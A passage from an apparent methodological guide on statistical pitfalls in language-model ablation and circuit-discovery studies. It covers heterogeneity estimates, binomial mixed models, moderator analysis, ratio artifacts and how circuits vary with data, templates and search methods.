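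A study shouldn't use shrunken estimates to show how much the effects vary, because they vary less than the true effects. In the example, the standard deviation is 0.14 for the true effects, 0.20 for the measured effects and 0.10 for the shrunken estimates. A study can plot a histogram of the measured effects, which will be too wide, or of the shrunken estimates, which will be too narrow, provided it reports τ separately.

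### Where the simple method breaks

Unlike most of the other calculations, the moment estimator τ̂² = S² − v̄ needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution. *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* explains that the usual distribution of Q and the Q-profile interval assume that the estimates are normally distributed with known sampling variances. Neither assumption holds when each estimate comes from a few runs scored 1 or 0.

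Problems where every run agrees cause the most obvious trouble, because their estimated sampling variance is zero. Calculating Q then requires dividing by zero, and the shrinkage formula treats the measured effect as exact. The moment estimator is safer when every problem has the same number of runs, because it uses only the average sampling variance. The variance is underestimated for problems with unanimous runs but overestimated for others with the same underlying success rates, and these errors cancel over many problems.

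van Aert, van Assen and Viechtbauer (2019), in *Statistical properties of methods based on the Q‐statistic*, simulated medical trials to see how badly the intervals can fail. In one test they combined 160 trials with 30 patients per group, where 10% of the control patients had the outcome. The 95% Q-profile interval contained the true heterogeneity only 22% of the time. With the true sampling variances in place of the estimated ones, this rose to 92%. With 30 patients per group and 40 or 80 trials, the interval was reasonably accurate only when the control rate was at least 20%. Adding trials made the failures worse, because the interval became narrower around a biased value.

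The exact figures are for log odds ratios, so they don't carry over to differences in accuracy. But the conditions are worryingly common in ablation studies, many of which have hundreds of problems, a few dozen runs of each, and a model that solves most of them nearly every time.

When scores are bounded, their mean also limits their spread. Cabrera, Saxton-Knight and D'Arcy (2026), in *Too long; didn't solve*, point out that failure rates with a mean of μ can't have a variance above μ(1 − μ). The same limit applies to ablation effects if the model solves every problem when intact, because each effect then lies between 0 and 1. τ could be as high as 0.40 for a unit with a mean effect of 0.20, but only 0.14 for a unit with a mean effect of 0.02. The more important unit may therefore look more variable partly because its higher mean allows a larger spread.

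Even a correct τ² can mislead if the distribution is skewed or has two peaks. Suppose the true effect is 0.60 on one problem in nine and 0.15 on the others. The mean is still 0.20 and τ² is still 0.02. But the range from −0.08 to 0.48 includes negative effects, although the clause never does harm, and excludes the problems where the clause matters most. If the errors are as large as before, a measured effect of 0.60 has about a 95% chance of coming from the high group, so the best estimate is 0.58, whereas shrinkage gives 0.40.

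A histogram of forty noisy effects may not show the second peak, because only four or five problems would belong to it. To check for it, the experimenter can rerun the problems with the largest measured effects. If the true effects are normally distributed across problems, the new estimates will fall about halfway back to the mean, but if there are two peaks, the new estimates for problems in the high group will stay near 0.60.

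### Modelling the runs directly

A binomial mixed model avoids estimating a separate sampling variance for each problem. It works with the counts of successes and failures:

log-odds of success on problem i = α + a_i + (β + b_i)x,

where x is 1 for intact runs and 0 for ablated runs. The average effect is β, and a_i allows for the difficulty of problem i. The problem-level slope b_i is the amount by which the unit's effect on that problem differs from the average, so the variance of b_i is the heterogeneity. Twenty successes out of 20 cause no difficulty, because the binomial distribution already describes how often a success rate below 1 produces such a result. Veroniki and colleagues mention models of this kind as an alternative when events are rare.

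The regression must include slopes that let the unit's effect vary across problems. A regression without them treats the effect as the same on every problem, and if the effect actually varies, the standard error of its average will usually be too small. *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (Lu, Song and Wang, 2025) used mixed-effects regressions to analyse another kind of intervention, pushing a model's internal activity along a chosen direction. The average slope was 0.795 for choices between words such as "correct" and "incorrect", and 0.03 for neutral words, which was not statistically significant. These averages show that the direction matters more for the first type of word than for the second. Testing whether it acts equally on every pair of words would also require the variance of the slopes.

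That variance is easy to misread as negligible unless one takes its square root. Cabrera and colleagues gave five models 607 mathematics problems, with five attempts at each, and fitted a linear mixed model in which the effect of prompt length on failure could differ between models. They describe the slopes' variance of 0.006 as very small, but the standard deviation is 0.077, about two-thirds of the average slope of 0.118. Taken at face value, these numbers are compatible with a model whose failures hardly increase with prompt length. Cabrera and colleagues caution that there are only five models and that failure rates are bounded, so the data don't support a firm conclusion either way.

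The binomial model measures heterogeneity in log-odds, which can differ from heterogeneity in accuracy. Suppose an ablation lowers the log-odds of success by 1 on every problem, and equal numbers of problems have intact accuracies of 0.50, 0.80, 0.95 and 0.99. Heterogeneity is then zero in log-odds, but τ is 0.09 in accuracy. Deeks and colleagues note the same conflict between odds ratios and risk differences in medical trials. To express the fitted model's heterogeneity in accuracy, the experimenter can simulate many problems from it, convert each problem's intact and ablated log-odds to success rates, and take the standard deviation of the differences between the two rates.

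A parametric bootstrap provides a test of equal effects that doesn't rely on the chi-squared distribution:

1. Fit the binomial model without the slopes b_i, so that problems differ in difficulty but not in the effect on log-odds.
2. Use the fitted model to simulate 20 intact and 20 ablated runs for each of forty problems.
3. Calculate the standard deviation of the forty estimated effects, exactly as in the real study.
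4. Repeat this several thousand times and count how often the simulated standard deviation is at least as large as the real one.

If the sampling variance is about 0.02 and differences in difficulty add little, 95% of the simulated standard deviations will lie between about 0.11 and 0.17. The observed 0.20 is well above that range. The simulation automatically accounts for unanimous runs, small samples and the limits at 0 and 1. Because it holds the effect constant in log-odds, it also accounts for any spread in accuracy caused only by differences in difficulty. The simulation is better suited to testing for heterogeneity than to measuring it. Veroniki and colleagues report that the coverage of bootstrap confidence intervals for τ² is often far above or below the nominal level.

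### A decomposition of creative writing by twelve models

In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) applied a similar decomposition to a task with no right answer. They asked 12 models to think of uses for a plastic bottle. Each model answered each of ten versions of the prompt 100 times, for a total of 12,000 responses. One version was a plain instruction, five used strategies such as giving the model a creative persona, and four made minor changes such as adding typing errors. An automated system rated the originality of the ideas from 1 to 5, and fluency was measured by the number of ideas.

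For model m, prompt p and run r, they fitted

Y_mpr = μ + α_m + β_p + (αβ)_mp + ε_mpr.

The terms after the overall mean μ stand for the model, the prompt, their interaction, and the variation between runs of the same prompt on the same model. The interaction is the closest counterpart to an ablation study's τ² because it measures how much the effect of changing the prompt differs between models.

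| Source of variance | Originality | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Choice of prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Interaction of model and prompt | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Runs of the same prompt on the same model | 10.6% | 33.7% |

Haase and colleagues use these results to criticise studies that run each prompt once. They compare the practice to the fixed-effect fallacy in psychology, where researchers treat a random sample, such as the words or pictures in an experiment, as the whole population of interest. A single model response is also a random sample. If the analysis has no term for variation between runs, it attributes that variation to other terms. With one run per combination, noise would be inseparable from the interaction, which would appear to account for about 23% of the variance in originality instead of 12%.

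The shares depend on which prompts the study included. The minor changes had little effect on originality, so a study of typing errors and paraphrases alone would have found a much smaller share for prompts. The reported confidence intervals don't reflect this dependence. For originality, the interval for the prompt share is only 35.8% to 37.1%, because the bootstrap resampled runs while keeping the same ten prompts and 12 models. The interval therefore shows only how the share might change if the same prompts were run again. If the ten prompts were a random sample from a larger normal population, the variance between prompts could plausibly be half the estimate or three times as large. Resampling only the runs is a version of the fallacy, because it treats the ten prompts as the only ones that matter.

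An ablation study can mistake noise for real variation between problems if it treats one run as a problem's true score. It can also make the mean effect look too precise if it treats its sample of problems as the whole population. In the worked example, a claim about only those forty problems needs a standard error that reflects sampling error alone, which is √(0.02/40) = 0.022. For a claim about the population they came from, the standard error must also include the variation between problems, which raises it to √(0.04/40) = 0.032.

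## Finding what the real variation depends on

An estimate of τ shows how much a unit's true effect varies across problems, but not why. In the forty-problem study, where τ was 0.14, the clause might matter more in long prompts, in certain templates or on problems that are hard for the model. Statisticians call a characteristic such as prompt length a moderator if the effect varies with it. Some apparent moderators are artifacts of how the effect is calculated, and an experimenter should rule these out before looking for differences in how the model works.

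### Equal effects on one scale vary on another

An ablation that lowers the log-odds of success by the same amount on every problem can lower accuracy by different amounts. The table compares such an ablation with two others that also have a constant effect on some scale.

| What the ablation does on every problem | Drop from 0.50 | Drop from 0.73 | Drop from 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers the log-odds of success by 2 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.11 |
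| Removes a fifth of the successes | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Raises the failure rate by half | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.01 |

The drop in accuracy is largest at a medium baseline in the first row, grows as the baseline rises in the second, and shrinks as the baseline rises in the third. A straight line would fit the first row poorly.

Medical researchers also have to choose a scale for measuring effects. Deeks and colleagues report that odds ratios and risk ratios are usually more consistent across trials than differences in risk. But they advise against picking whichever scale looks most consistent in the data at hand, because this can make the combined result seem more precise than it is. They suggest analysing the data on a relative scale and then converting the result to absolute terms. For ablations inside the network, log-odds are a sensible default because components add their contributions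 to the logits. The experimenter should choose the scale before seeing the effects.

If an ablation lowers accuracy on some problems and raises it on others, its effect will change sign between them whichever of the three scales we use.

### Plotting the effect against the baseline

Baseline accuracy is an obvious candidate moderator, but it is easy to analyse wrongly. If an experimenter plots each problem's estimated effect against its measured intact accuracy, the points will slope upwards even if the ablation has the same effect on every problem. This happens because a lucky set of intact runs raises the estimated effect and the measured accuracy by the same amount.

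This is a form of regression to the mean, and Fontanari and Santos (2025), in *When correcting for regression to the mean is worse than no correction*, give a formula for its size. They subtract in the opposite order. For Δ as defined here, the formula becomes

fitted slope = bR + (1 − R),

where b is the true slope and R is the reliability of the baseline, meaning the share of the variance in measured baselines that reflects real differences between problems.

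Suppose the true baselines have a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.10, and each problem has 20 intact runs. The variance of the true baselines is 0.01 and the average sampling variance is 0.0075, so R = 0.01/0.0175 = 0.57. If the ablation lowers accuracy by 0.20 on every problem, b is zero but the fitted slope is 0.43. A problem with a measured baseline of 0.95 will appear to have an effect 0.13 larger than one with a measured baseline of 0.65.

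The experimenter can remove the false slope by using ten of the intact runs for the horizontal axis and the other ten to calculate the effect. But noise in the baseline then flattens any real slope, a problem called regression dilution. Fontanari and Santos (2026) show in *The Same Problem by Different Names* that the fitted slope is then bR, where b is the true slope and R is the reliability of the baseline. With only ten runs, R is 0.40, so a true slope of 0.50 would appear as 0.20. Dividing the fitted slope by R corrects this on average. With 100 new intact runs per problem for the horizontal axis, R would be 0.87 and the correction would be small.

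Corrected slopes can be very imprecise in small studies. In simulations with 100 subjects, Fontanari and Santos found that one such correction roughly doubled the variance of the slope and became unstable with fewer than 50 subjects. They prefer to leave the slope uncorrected and test it against the value that a constant effect would produce, which is 1 − R for Δ. Researchers can estimate R from an ablation study's own data if they repeat runs, but not from the data of a medical study with only one measurement before treatment and one after.

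Another solution is to model the baseline and its error together. Tran and Guolo (2025), in *Modeling the Role of Baseline Risk and Additional Study‐Level Covariates in Meta‐Analysis*, describe a model for medical trials that carries over directly:

ablated log-odds = β₀ + β₁ × (intact log-odds) + β₂z + ε.

Here z is another moderator, such as prompt length, and the variance of ε is the heterogeneity that remains. The log-odds are the true values, which the model links to the observed successes and failures through binomial distributions. If β₁ is 1, the effect in log-odds doesn't depend on the baseline. If β₁ is below 1, the ablation lowers the log-odds more on easier problems. Length and template need no correction for measurement error because the experimenter knows them exactly. The model assumes that the true baselines follow a normal distribution in log-odds, and the fit can fail when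 there are few problems.

### Scores that divide by a small number

Ratios create another kind of false variation. Researchers often report an effect as a ratio, such as the fraction of the model's original behaviour that a circuit reproduces. This ratio can become very large when the original behaviour is close to zero.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, investigated this as one of three kinds of variance: between samples of data, between phrasings and between individual prompts. One of their tasks was subject–verb agreement, where a model should follow "The books on the table" with a plural verb. They measured how much the model's preference for the right verb form changed when the subject changed from singular to plural, or the reverse. Let Q be this change in the full model and Q′ the change when only the circuit responds to the new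 subject. The circuit's unfaithfulness is

U = |1 − Q′/Q|,

which is zero for a perfect circuit.

In GPT-2 small, most prompts from one template had low unfaithfulness, but one prompt scored about 20. Averaging over different prompts couldn't have caused this, because Wu and colleagues had found a separate circuit for each prompt. The extreme scores mostly came from prompts where Q was near zero. Without the division, the gap between circuit and model tended to be larger when Q was large.

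| Prompt | Full model (Q) | Circuit (Q′) | Gap (Q − Q′) | Unfaithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.05 | −0.04 | 4.00 |

The circuit is about equally close to the model on all three prompts, but prompt 3 raises the average unfaithfulness to 1.4. Wu and colleagues recommend adding up the behaviour over all prompts before dividing, which gives |1 − 0.68/0.71| = 0.04. This is much more stable, but errors in opposite directions cancel. Dividing the sum of the absolute gaps by the sum of Q gives 0.15, which may be a fairer summary here.

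The division doesn't explain everything. When Q was large, the most important connections contributed disproportionately more, while the many minor ones changed little, an effect Wu and colleagues call selective contribution scaling. A circuit of fixed size therefore left out a larger share of the total contribution on prompts where Q was small. The correlations held for most templates in two small models. On a year-comparison task, the gap rose and then fell as Q increased, and Wu and colleagues restricted the analysis to the lower 70% of the range.

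Unfaithfulness on a single prompt can also change erratically as the circuit grows. For the prompt with the most extreme score, it was 0.27 with 31 connections and about 80 with a larger circuit. A small circuit can match the model on one prompt by coincidence.

An ablation study has the same problem if it divides each drop in accuracy by the accuracy without ablation, or if it reports the share of a logit difference that a patch restores. The experimenter should look for moderators of the raw effect. If a ratio is necessary, the experimenter should report its denominator too.

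### Wording and prompt structure

Wu and colleagues also found differences that division can't explain. They identified a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts that used different templates for the same task. In GPT-2 small, the subject–verb templates fell into two groups. Circuits within a group shared many connections, while circuits from different groups shared almost none. Circuits also varied with the template on the other two tasks, and in Pythia-160M.

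Noise in the scoring method can also make circuits differ. To measure this, the paper that introduced the CEAP scoring method drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000, keeping templates separate, and compared the circuits from each set. The usual method, EAP-IG, changes the input from one version to the other in small steps, averages the gradient over the steps, and multiplies that average by the total change in a connection's activation. CEAP instead multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in activation during that step. This matters when an activation changes most at the point where it has no effect on the output. In one of the paper's examples, EAP-IG ranks a connection that changes the output by 2/3 above one that changes it by 1. When the data changed, CEAP's circuits overlapped as much as or more than EAP-IG's, so some of the apparent variation came from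 the estimator.

The differences between templates remained with CEAP. Wu and colleagues tested whether they disappeared in models trained to have few nonzero weights, which tend to have smaller circuits. On a task about closing quotation marks in code, circuits from different templates shared 21% to 34% of their combined connections in these models, compared with about 37% in ordinary ones. Two random circuits of that size would share about 3%, so the overlap between templates was well above chance in both kinds of model.

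Wu and colleagues' results show that an average over templates can hide large differences. They also conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can phrase a task in countless ways. The number of phrasings alone doesn't establish this, since the subject–verb templates in GPT-2 small formed only two groups, and new templates might fall into the same groups.

Which feature of the prompt matters can depend on the model. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a circuit for each prompt in the name-completion task. They varied the order of the two names and used 15 different wordings, then grouped prompts with similar circuits. In GPT-2 small, the prompts split cleanly by name order, with no clear grouping by wording. In Pythia-160M, they formed many small groups that followed the wording.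 An experimenter who found that name order was the moderator in one model could easily be wrong to assume the same of the other.

Some of the variation was in the signals a component received, not in which component the model used. One attention head in GPT-2 small helped copy the right name whether that name came first or second. When it came second, the head received a signal whose automated description was "second item in a parallel pair". When it came first, the head received more general signals about sentence structure. Franco and colleagues caution that these descriptions are only suggestive, because a language model wrote and judged them.

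In a multilingual model, circuits grouped first by name order and then by language. Circuits for related languages were more alike, with a correlation of 0.88 between circuit distance and genetic distance, though this was across only six pairs of languages.

The connections a model relies on can change gradually with the position of the item it is asked about. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B lists of objects in boxes and asked what a particular box contained. The circuit for questions about the first item reproduced 93% of the model's behaviour on those questions, but only 27% on questions about the eighth. Circuits for neighbouring positions shared 60% to 76% of their combined connections, compared with 41% for the first and eighth.

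Rai and colleagues tested 136 pairs of task variants that differed in syntax, complexity or subject matter, over four tasks and three models. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs only one of the circuits did, and in 7 neither did. They counted a failure only if the loss was larger than a noise floor, which they estimated by resampling the test prompts. The noise floor doesn't include the variation from finding the circuit again with new data, so some of the one-way failures may be noise. The largest losses are probably too big to be noise, but even they may not mean that the model uses different mechanisms for the two variants, since several circuits can sometimes do the same job.

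### Two nearly identical questions

Real variation can be difficult to explain. When Clarke and colleagues deleted the word "hard" from one question, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 100% to about 0%. On a nearly identical question, many deletions raised its accuracy from 8% to nearly 100%.

Sampling error can't explain such results. If the deletion had no effect, the chance of 100 successes followed by 100 failures would be at most 1 in 2²⁰⁰, whatever the true success rate. That chance remains negligible even after a search through hundreds of tokens. A change from 8% to 99% is about 31 standard errors. These calculations assume independent runs, but no plausible dependence would explain the same reversal across many separate deletions.

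In their diagram of the results, Clarke and colleagues also label ordinary words with smaller effects, if deleting the word changes accuracy by at least 0.04. The next table shows how often a token with no effect would meet this threshold by chance, with 100 runs per condition.

| True accuracy on the question | Standard error of the effect | Tokens with no effect that would get a label |
|---|---|---|
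| 0.50 | 0.071 | 62% |
| 0.08 or 0.92 | 0.038 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.014 | 2% |
| 1.00 | 0 | None |

The percentages are averages over many questions, because all the tokens in a question share a baseline. The threshold was for labelling the diagram, not for testing significance, but a reader who counted labels would conclude that questions of medium difficulty depend on far more words. For a question with 60 tokens and a baseline of 0.50, a Bonferroni threshold would be about 0.24.

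The opposite signs on the two questions partly result from the limits on accuracy. The model gives the same wrong answer to the second question in 92% of runs, so it isn't guessing. On both questions, deletions switch it from one fairly stable answer to the other. Scoring how often the model answers "yes" would make the questions comparable and show whether deletions consistently push it toward one answer.

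The sampling temperature also affects how large these changes look. If the true success rate falls from at least 97% to at most 3%, the log-odds fall by at least about 7. At a temperature of 1, this would be a large shift in the model's preference between two single-token answers. At a temperature of 0.1, the same change in accuracy needs a shift of only about 0.7, because the sampler divides the logits by the temperature.

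Clarke and colleagues argue that the model relies on superficial patterns, probably learned from published examples of the benchmark, CLADDER. They have other evidence for this:

- A simple classifier that used features such as question length, certain phrases and the first two probabilities answered 87% of the questions correctly.
- When they deleted probabilities that were needed for the answer, leading models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance.
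- Commercial models scored close to chance on CounterBench, a similar benchmark from another group.

This makes shortcuts a plausible explanation for much of the models' success on CLADDER, but it is less informative about why one deletion reverses an answer. The simple classifier, trained only on CLADDER, scored 79% on CounterBench, so its shortcuts transferred well. If the commercial models had relied on the same shortcuts, they should have beaten chance there too. Clarke and colleagues acknowledge that the models don't seem to use the same combination of features.

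Another explanation is that the model attempts the right calculation but does it unreliably. The deletions were made in one type of question, which asks for an overall probability and requires combining several others. GPT-5.2 got 74.9% of these questions right without its reasoning mode and 99.1% with it, and Clarke and colleagues appear to have run the deletions with reasoning off. A rough calculation made without intermediate steps could be sensitive to small changes in the text even if the model had never seen the benchmark. A third possible explanation is that the deletions break the grammar, which the paraphrase controls described earlier could test.

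Repeating the deletions with reasoning turned on would help separate these explanations, as would testing an open model before and after training on CLADDER. Clarke and colleagues have already trained four such models, which all scored between 52% and 64% before training and above 80% after 2,000 examples. If learned patterns cause the sensitivity, deletions should change the log-odds of "yes" much more after training than before.

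### Testing candidate moderators

A moderator analysis should begin before the experimenter has seen the effects.

1. Choose the scale and list a few candidate moderators, such as baseline accuracy, template, prompt length and the position of the token. Give a reason for expecting each one to change the effect.
2. Measure the moderators without using the runs that will estimate the effects.
3. Fit them together in a regression that allows for sampling error and remaining heterogeneity.
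4. Calculate how much of τ² they explain.
5. Test the fitted model on new problems.

Deeks and colleagues suggest at least ten trials for each characteristic tested, and warn that even this is too few when the characteristic's values are unevenly spread. By that standard, forty problems are enough to test at most four characteristics. They also distinguish a characteristic that predicts the outcome from one that changes the effect of treatment. For example, a long prompt may be harder for the model without making any particular clause more important.

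The regression for two moderators is

Δ̂_i = β₀ + β₁z₁ᵢ + β₂z₂ᵢ + uᵢ + eᵢ,

where uᵢ is the part of the true effect that the moderators don't predict and eᵢ is the sampling error. If τ²_res is the variance of uᵢ, the moderators explain

1 − τ²_res/τ²

of the heterogeneity.

In the forty-problem example, the estimated effects have a variance of 0.04, half of it noise. Suppose twenty problems use template A, with a mean effect of 0.30, and the other twenty use template B, with a mean of 0.10. The total sum of squares is 39 × 0.04 = 1.56. The difference between templates accounts for 40 × 0.10² = 0.40, which leaves 1.16. Dividing by 38 gives a variance of 0.0305 within templates. Subtracting the sampling variance of 0.02 gives τ²_res = 0.0105, so the template explains 1 − 0.0105/0.02, or about 47%, of the real variation. An ordinary R² would be 0.40/1.56 = 26%, because its denominator includes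 noise that no moderator could explain.

The difference of 0.20 between the templates is 3.6 standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The share of the heterogeneity that the template explains is much less certain, because the Q-profile method gives a 95% interval for τ²_res of about 0.0004 to 0.031. The template might explain nearly all the heterogeneity or only a small part of it, so the study should report the interval.

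Searching for moderators after seeing the effects can turn up spurious ones that look convincing. If an experimenter tries 20 irrelevant characteristics on these forty problems, the best one will typically have a correlation of about 0.34 with the measured effects and appear to explain 18% of τ². Testing the moderator on new problems protects against this. The experimenter keeps the fitted predictions, here 0.30 and 0.10, and calculates the average squared difference between them and the new estimates. If this is 0.035, subtracting the sampling variance of 0.02 leaves 0.015. If τ² among the new problems is 0.02, that remainder is 25% smaller, so the template explains 25% of the heterogeneity there. The figure can be negative if the predictions are worse than using the new problems' mean.

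Putting new names and numbers into the same templates tests only whether the difference between those templates is reproducible. Testing a claim about what makes a template sensitive, such as the order of the names, requires templates that weren't in the original fit.

A moderator may predict the variation well without causing it. Deeks and colleagues give the example of bone marrow transplants from siblings, where the donor's age might predict success only because the patient's age matters and siblings tend to be close in age. Similarly, long prompts may contain harder problems, and a token's position may depend on the template. A regression often can't separate the effects of such closely related moderators.

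An ablation study has an advantage over a review of finished trials, because the experimenter can change the moderator directly. Each problem can appear in both templates, or with and without an irrelevant paragraph that makes it longer. The experimenter measures the ablation's effect on both versions of each problem and compares the two. Differences in difficulty between problems can't explain the result if the new wording leaves the problem itself unchanged.

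## Whether different importance scores mean different mechanisms

Ablating an attention head can lower accuracy in one template and not in another even when the model uses the same mechanism in both, because a backup head may compensate for the loss in the second. Researchers usually argue about mechanisms by comparing whole circuits, but the way they build circuits from importance scores can turn small differences between scores into large differences between circuits.

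### From scores to a circuit

Many automated circuit searches measure or estimate each connection's effect for each input, then average over inputs. They rank the connections by the absolute value of the average, keep those above a cutoff, and drop any that no longer lead anywhere. A small difference in importance can therefore determine whether a connection is included in the circuit.

Suppose two connections have true average effects of 0.100 and 0.095, and the circuit can include only one of them. If each effect's standard deviation across inputs is half its mean, and the search uses 100 inputs, each average has a standard error of about 0.005. If the errors are independent, the weaker connection will rank higher about 23% of the time. With a standard deviation of 1.5 times the mean, this rises to 40%. Finding a circuit with hundreds of connections involves many comparisons this close,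 so a new sample of inputs can noticeably change the circuit even if the model is unchanged.

The usual measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of connections that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two circuits of 100 connections each that share 80 have an index of 80/120 = 0.67. The index also depends on the circuits' sizes. Two random circuits that each contain 3% of a model's connections have an expected index of about 0.015, but with 30% each it is about 0.18. If one circuit is twice as large as the other, the index can't exceed 0.5.

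### How much circuits change between samples

Méloux and colleagues traced how this instability carries over from single scores to finished circuits. When they computed effects exactly in gpt2-small, the spread was about half the mean, which reflects real variation across inputs and the altered prompts paired with them. When they used a gradient approximation, the spread often exceeded the mean, and the additional spread is estimator error.

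The excess is relative to the mean, because the approximation generally lowered both the mean and the standard deviation, but lowered the mean proportionally more. For example, suppose the mean falls from 0.10 to 0.02 and the standard deviation from 0.05 to 0.03. The absolute spread is smaller, but the gaps between connections have probably shrunk too. The search now needs nine times as many inputs to estimate the mean with the same relative precision.

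Méloux and colleagues tested how much circuits vary with the data by resampling each dataset 100 times with replacement and repeating the circuit search each time. They used gpt2-small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three tasks: name completion, subject–verb agreement, and predicting a year later than the one in the prompt. The average Jaccard index between circuits was 0.56, which for circuits of equal size means sharing about 72% of their connections. When they paraphrased the prompts instead, the average was 0.80, or about 89% of connections shared.

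These two averages cover different tasks, because there were no paraphrases for subject–verb agreement. On the five combinations of model and task in both, the index was 0.43 for redrawn data and 0.80 for paraphrases. It would be strange if redrawing the same prompts really changed a circuit more than rewording them. The circuits also differed in quality. For name completion in Llama-3.2-1B, circuits from redrawn data disagreed with the full model on 66% of inputs, compared with 16% for circuits from paraphrases. Something besides the wording probably differed between the two tests, so the results don't show that wording matters less than sampling.

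Many of the circuits were also tiny. On the original data, the standard method kept seven connections for name completion in each Llama model, and replacing just one of them lowers the index to 0.75. For subject–verb agreement in gpt2-small, it kept one connection, and every redrawn dataset gave the same circuit, so this task contributed a 1.00 to the average of 0.56.

The choice of method can matter even more than the sample. On the year task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, two versions of the same method produced circuits of 28 and 10 connections, with only three in common. One version used the mean score over inputs and the other the median, and their replacement values also differed. Each circuit gave a different answer from the full model on about 20% of inputs, so neither was clearly better by this measure.

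### When more data would not settle the matter

Instability that comes from a small sample shrinks as the sample grows. But if a circuit is non-identifiable, meaning that several different circuits meet the researchers' criteria equally well, no amount of data can single one out. Méloux and colleagues note that their results are consistent with non-identifiability but don't prove it.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for a name-completion circuit, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, a Jaccard index of 0.04. Random circuits of those sizes would have an index of about 0.02. When everything outside either circuit was set to zero, that circuit gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on every prompt.

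Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms for the task are active in the model at once, but their own results make this doubtful. When they removed the first circuit from the model, accuracy fell to 46%, no better than choosing between the two names at random, even though more than 90% of the second circuit was still in place. Either the 96 connections the two circuits share were essential, or zeroing more than a thousand connections disrupted the model in other ways. In both cases, although the second circuit works in isolation, it did not solve the task independently in the larger network.

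Circuits with low overlap can also share a small core. Across twenty searches, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit, but those 11 alone produced the right name more than 90% of the time. A core of three connections produced it 86.7% of the time. Without those three, searches found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy on the whole task. Yet when Chen and colleagues ran a separate search for each order of the two names, they found working circuits that didn't use the three connections. Whether the core was necessary therefore depended on which prompts were grouped into one task.

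Some of the non-uniqueness comes from a weak criterion for what counts as a circuit. With another search method, Chen and colleagues first required only that a name-completion circuit favour the right name, and the least similar pair of circuits had a similarity index of 0.06. When circuits had to match the model's whole output distribution, the lowest index was 0.34.

### Circuits for common and less common words

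Makou and colleagues tested whether circuits that look different also work differently. In their copying task, a model reads five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and the first five words again, and must then supply the target. All the words in a prompt came from one of four frequency bands, based on how often each word occurs in the models' training data. A fifth condition mixed the bands in proportion to their natural frequency.

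The search tested connections one at a time by replacing each one's value with its value from a prompt without the repetition. It left a connection out of the circuit if this barely changed the model's output. Makou and colleagues repeated the search with three new sets of words in each condition. They ran it on five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and found 75 circuits in all.

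| Model | Overlap within a condition | Overlap between conditions | Circuit's accuracy on its own condition | Accuracy on other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 42% | 39% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 92% | 90% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 96% | 95% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 93% | 90% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 88% | 86% |

Word frequency affected which connections the search selected, since the confidence interval for the difference in overlap excluded zero in every model. But two circuits from the same band differed almost as much as two from different bands, and the circuits worked nearly as well on the other bands as on their own. A researcher who ran only one search per band in Pythia-1.4B would have found an overlap of about 0.37 and could easily have concluded that the model handles common and less common words differently.

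A core of shared connections accounted for this. In the four models above 70 million parameters, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Connections found in all five recovered much less, from 67% in Pythia-160M down to 14% in Pythia-1.4B. Requiring a connection to appear in all five discards a useful one whenever a single search happens to return a substitute for it. This also helps explain why so few connections appeared in all twenty searches by Chen and colleagues.

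Makou and colleagues also report that connections specific to one condition raised accuracy on the other conditions by 81% to 97% of the gain on their own. This range may overstate how well these connections transfer. In all five models, adding them to the unanimous core raised accuracy by the same amount, to two decimal places, as replacing the core with the full circuit. Yet in another analysis, connections found in only one condition contributed almost nothing. The added set may therefore have included connections that several conditions shared. This possible problem doesn't affect the accuracies in the table, which come from whole circuits.

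### Differences that remained

In every model, circuits had a small but statistically significant advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points on their own condition. Makou and colleagues attribute this advantage to the ablation method because it disappeared under zero ablation. But zero ablation left the circuits of the three largest models almost unable to do the task, so an advantage could hardly have appeared there. With mean ablation, the estimated advantage in those models was 4.8 to 6.9 points, which is larger than the original estimate but too uncertain to be statistically significant. A small real difference between the bands is still possible.

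Transfer between bands in Pythia-1.4B was also asymmetric, which the averages in the table don't show. Circuits from the two less common bands scored 92% on the two more common ones, but circuits from the more common bands scored only 72% on the less common ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, since the circuits for less common words were larger and contained most of what the others used. Less common words may also be harder for any circuit. Comparing both kinds of circuit on the same less common words would separate these explanations.

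Makou and colleagues also took a model's internal state at the last position of one prompt and inserted it into another. In the four larger models, the output switched to the first prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, whether or not the prompts came from the same band. This is good evidence that the answer has the same format for common and less common words. It is weaker evidence about how the model finds the answer, because the swaps worked best in late layers, where much of the copying has probably already happened.

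Makou and colleagues also decoded a prediction from each layer and found that it settled on the final answer earlier for common words (61% to 72% of the way through the network) than for less common ones (78% to 90%). Ablating one middle layer might therefore have different effects for the two kinds of word even if the same circuit handled both.

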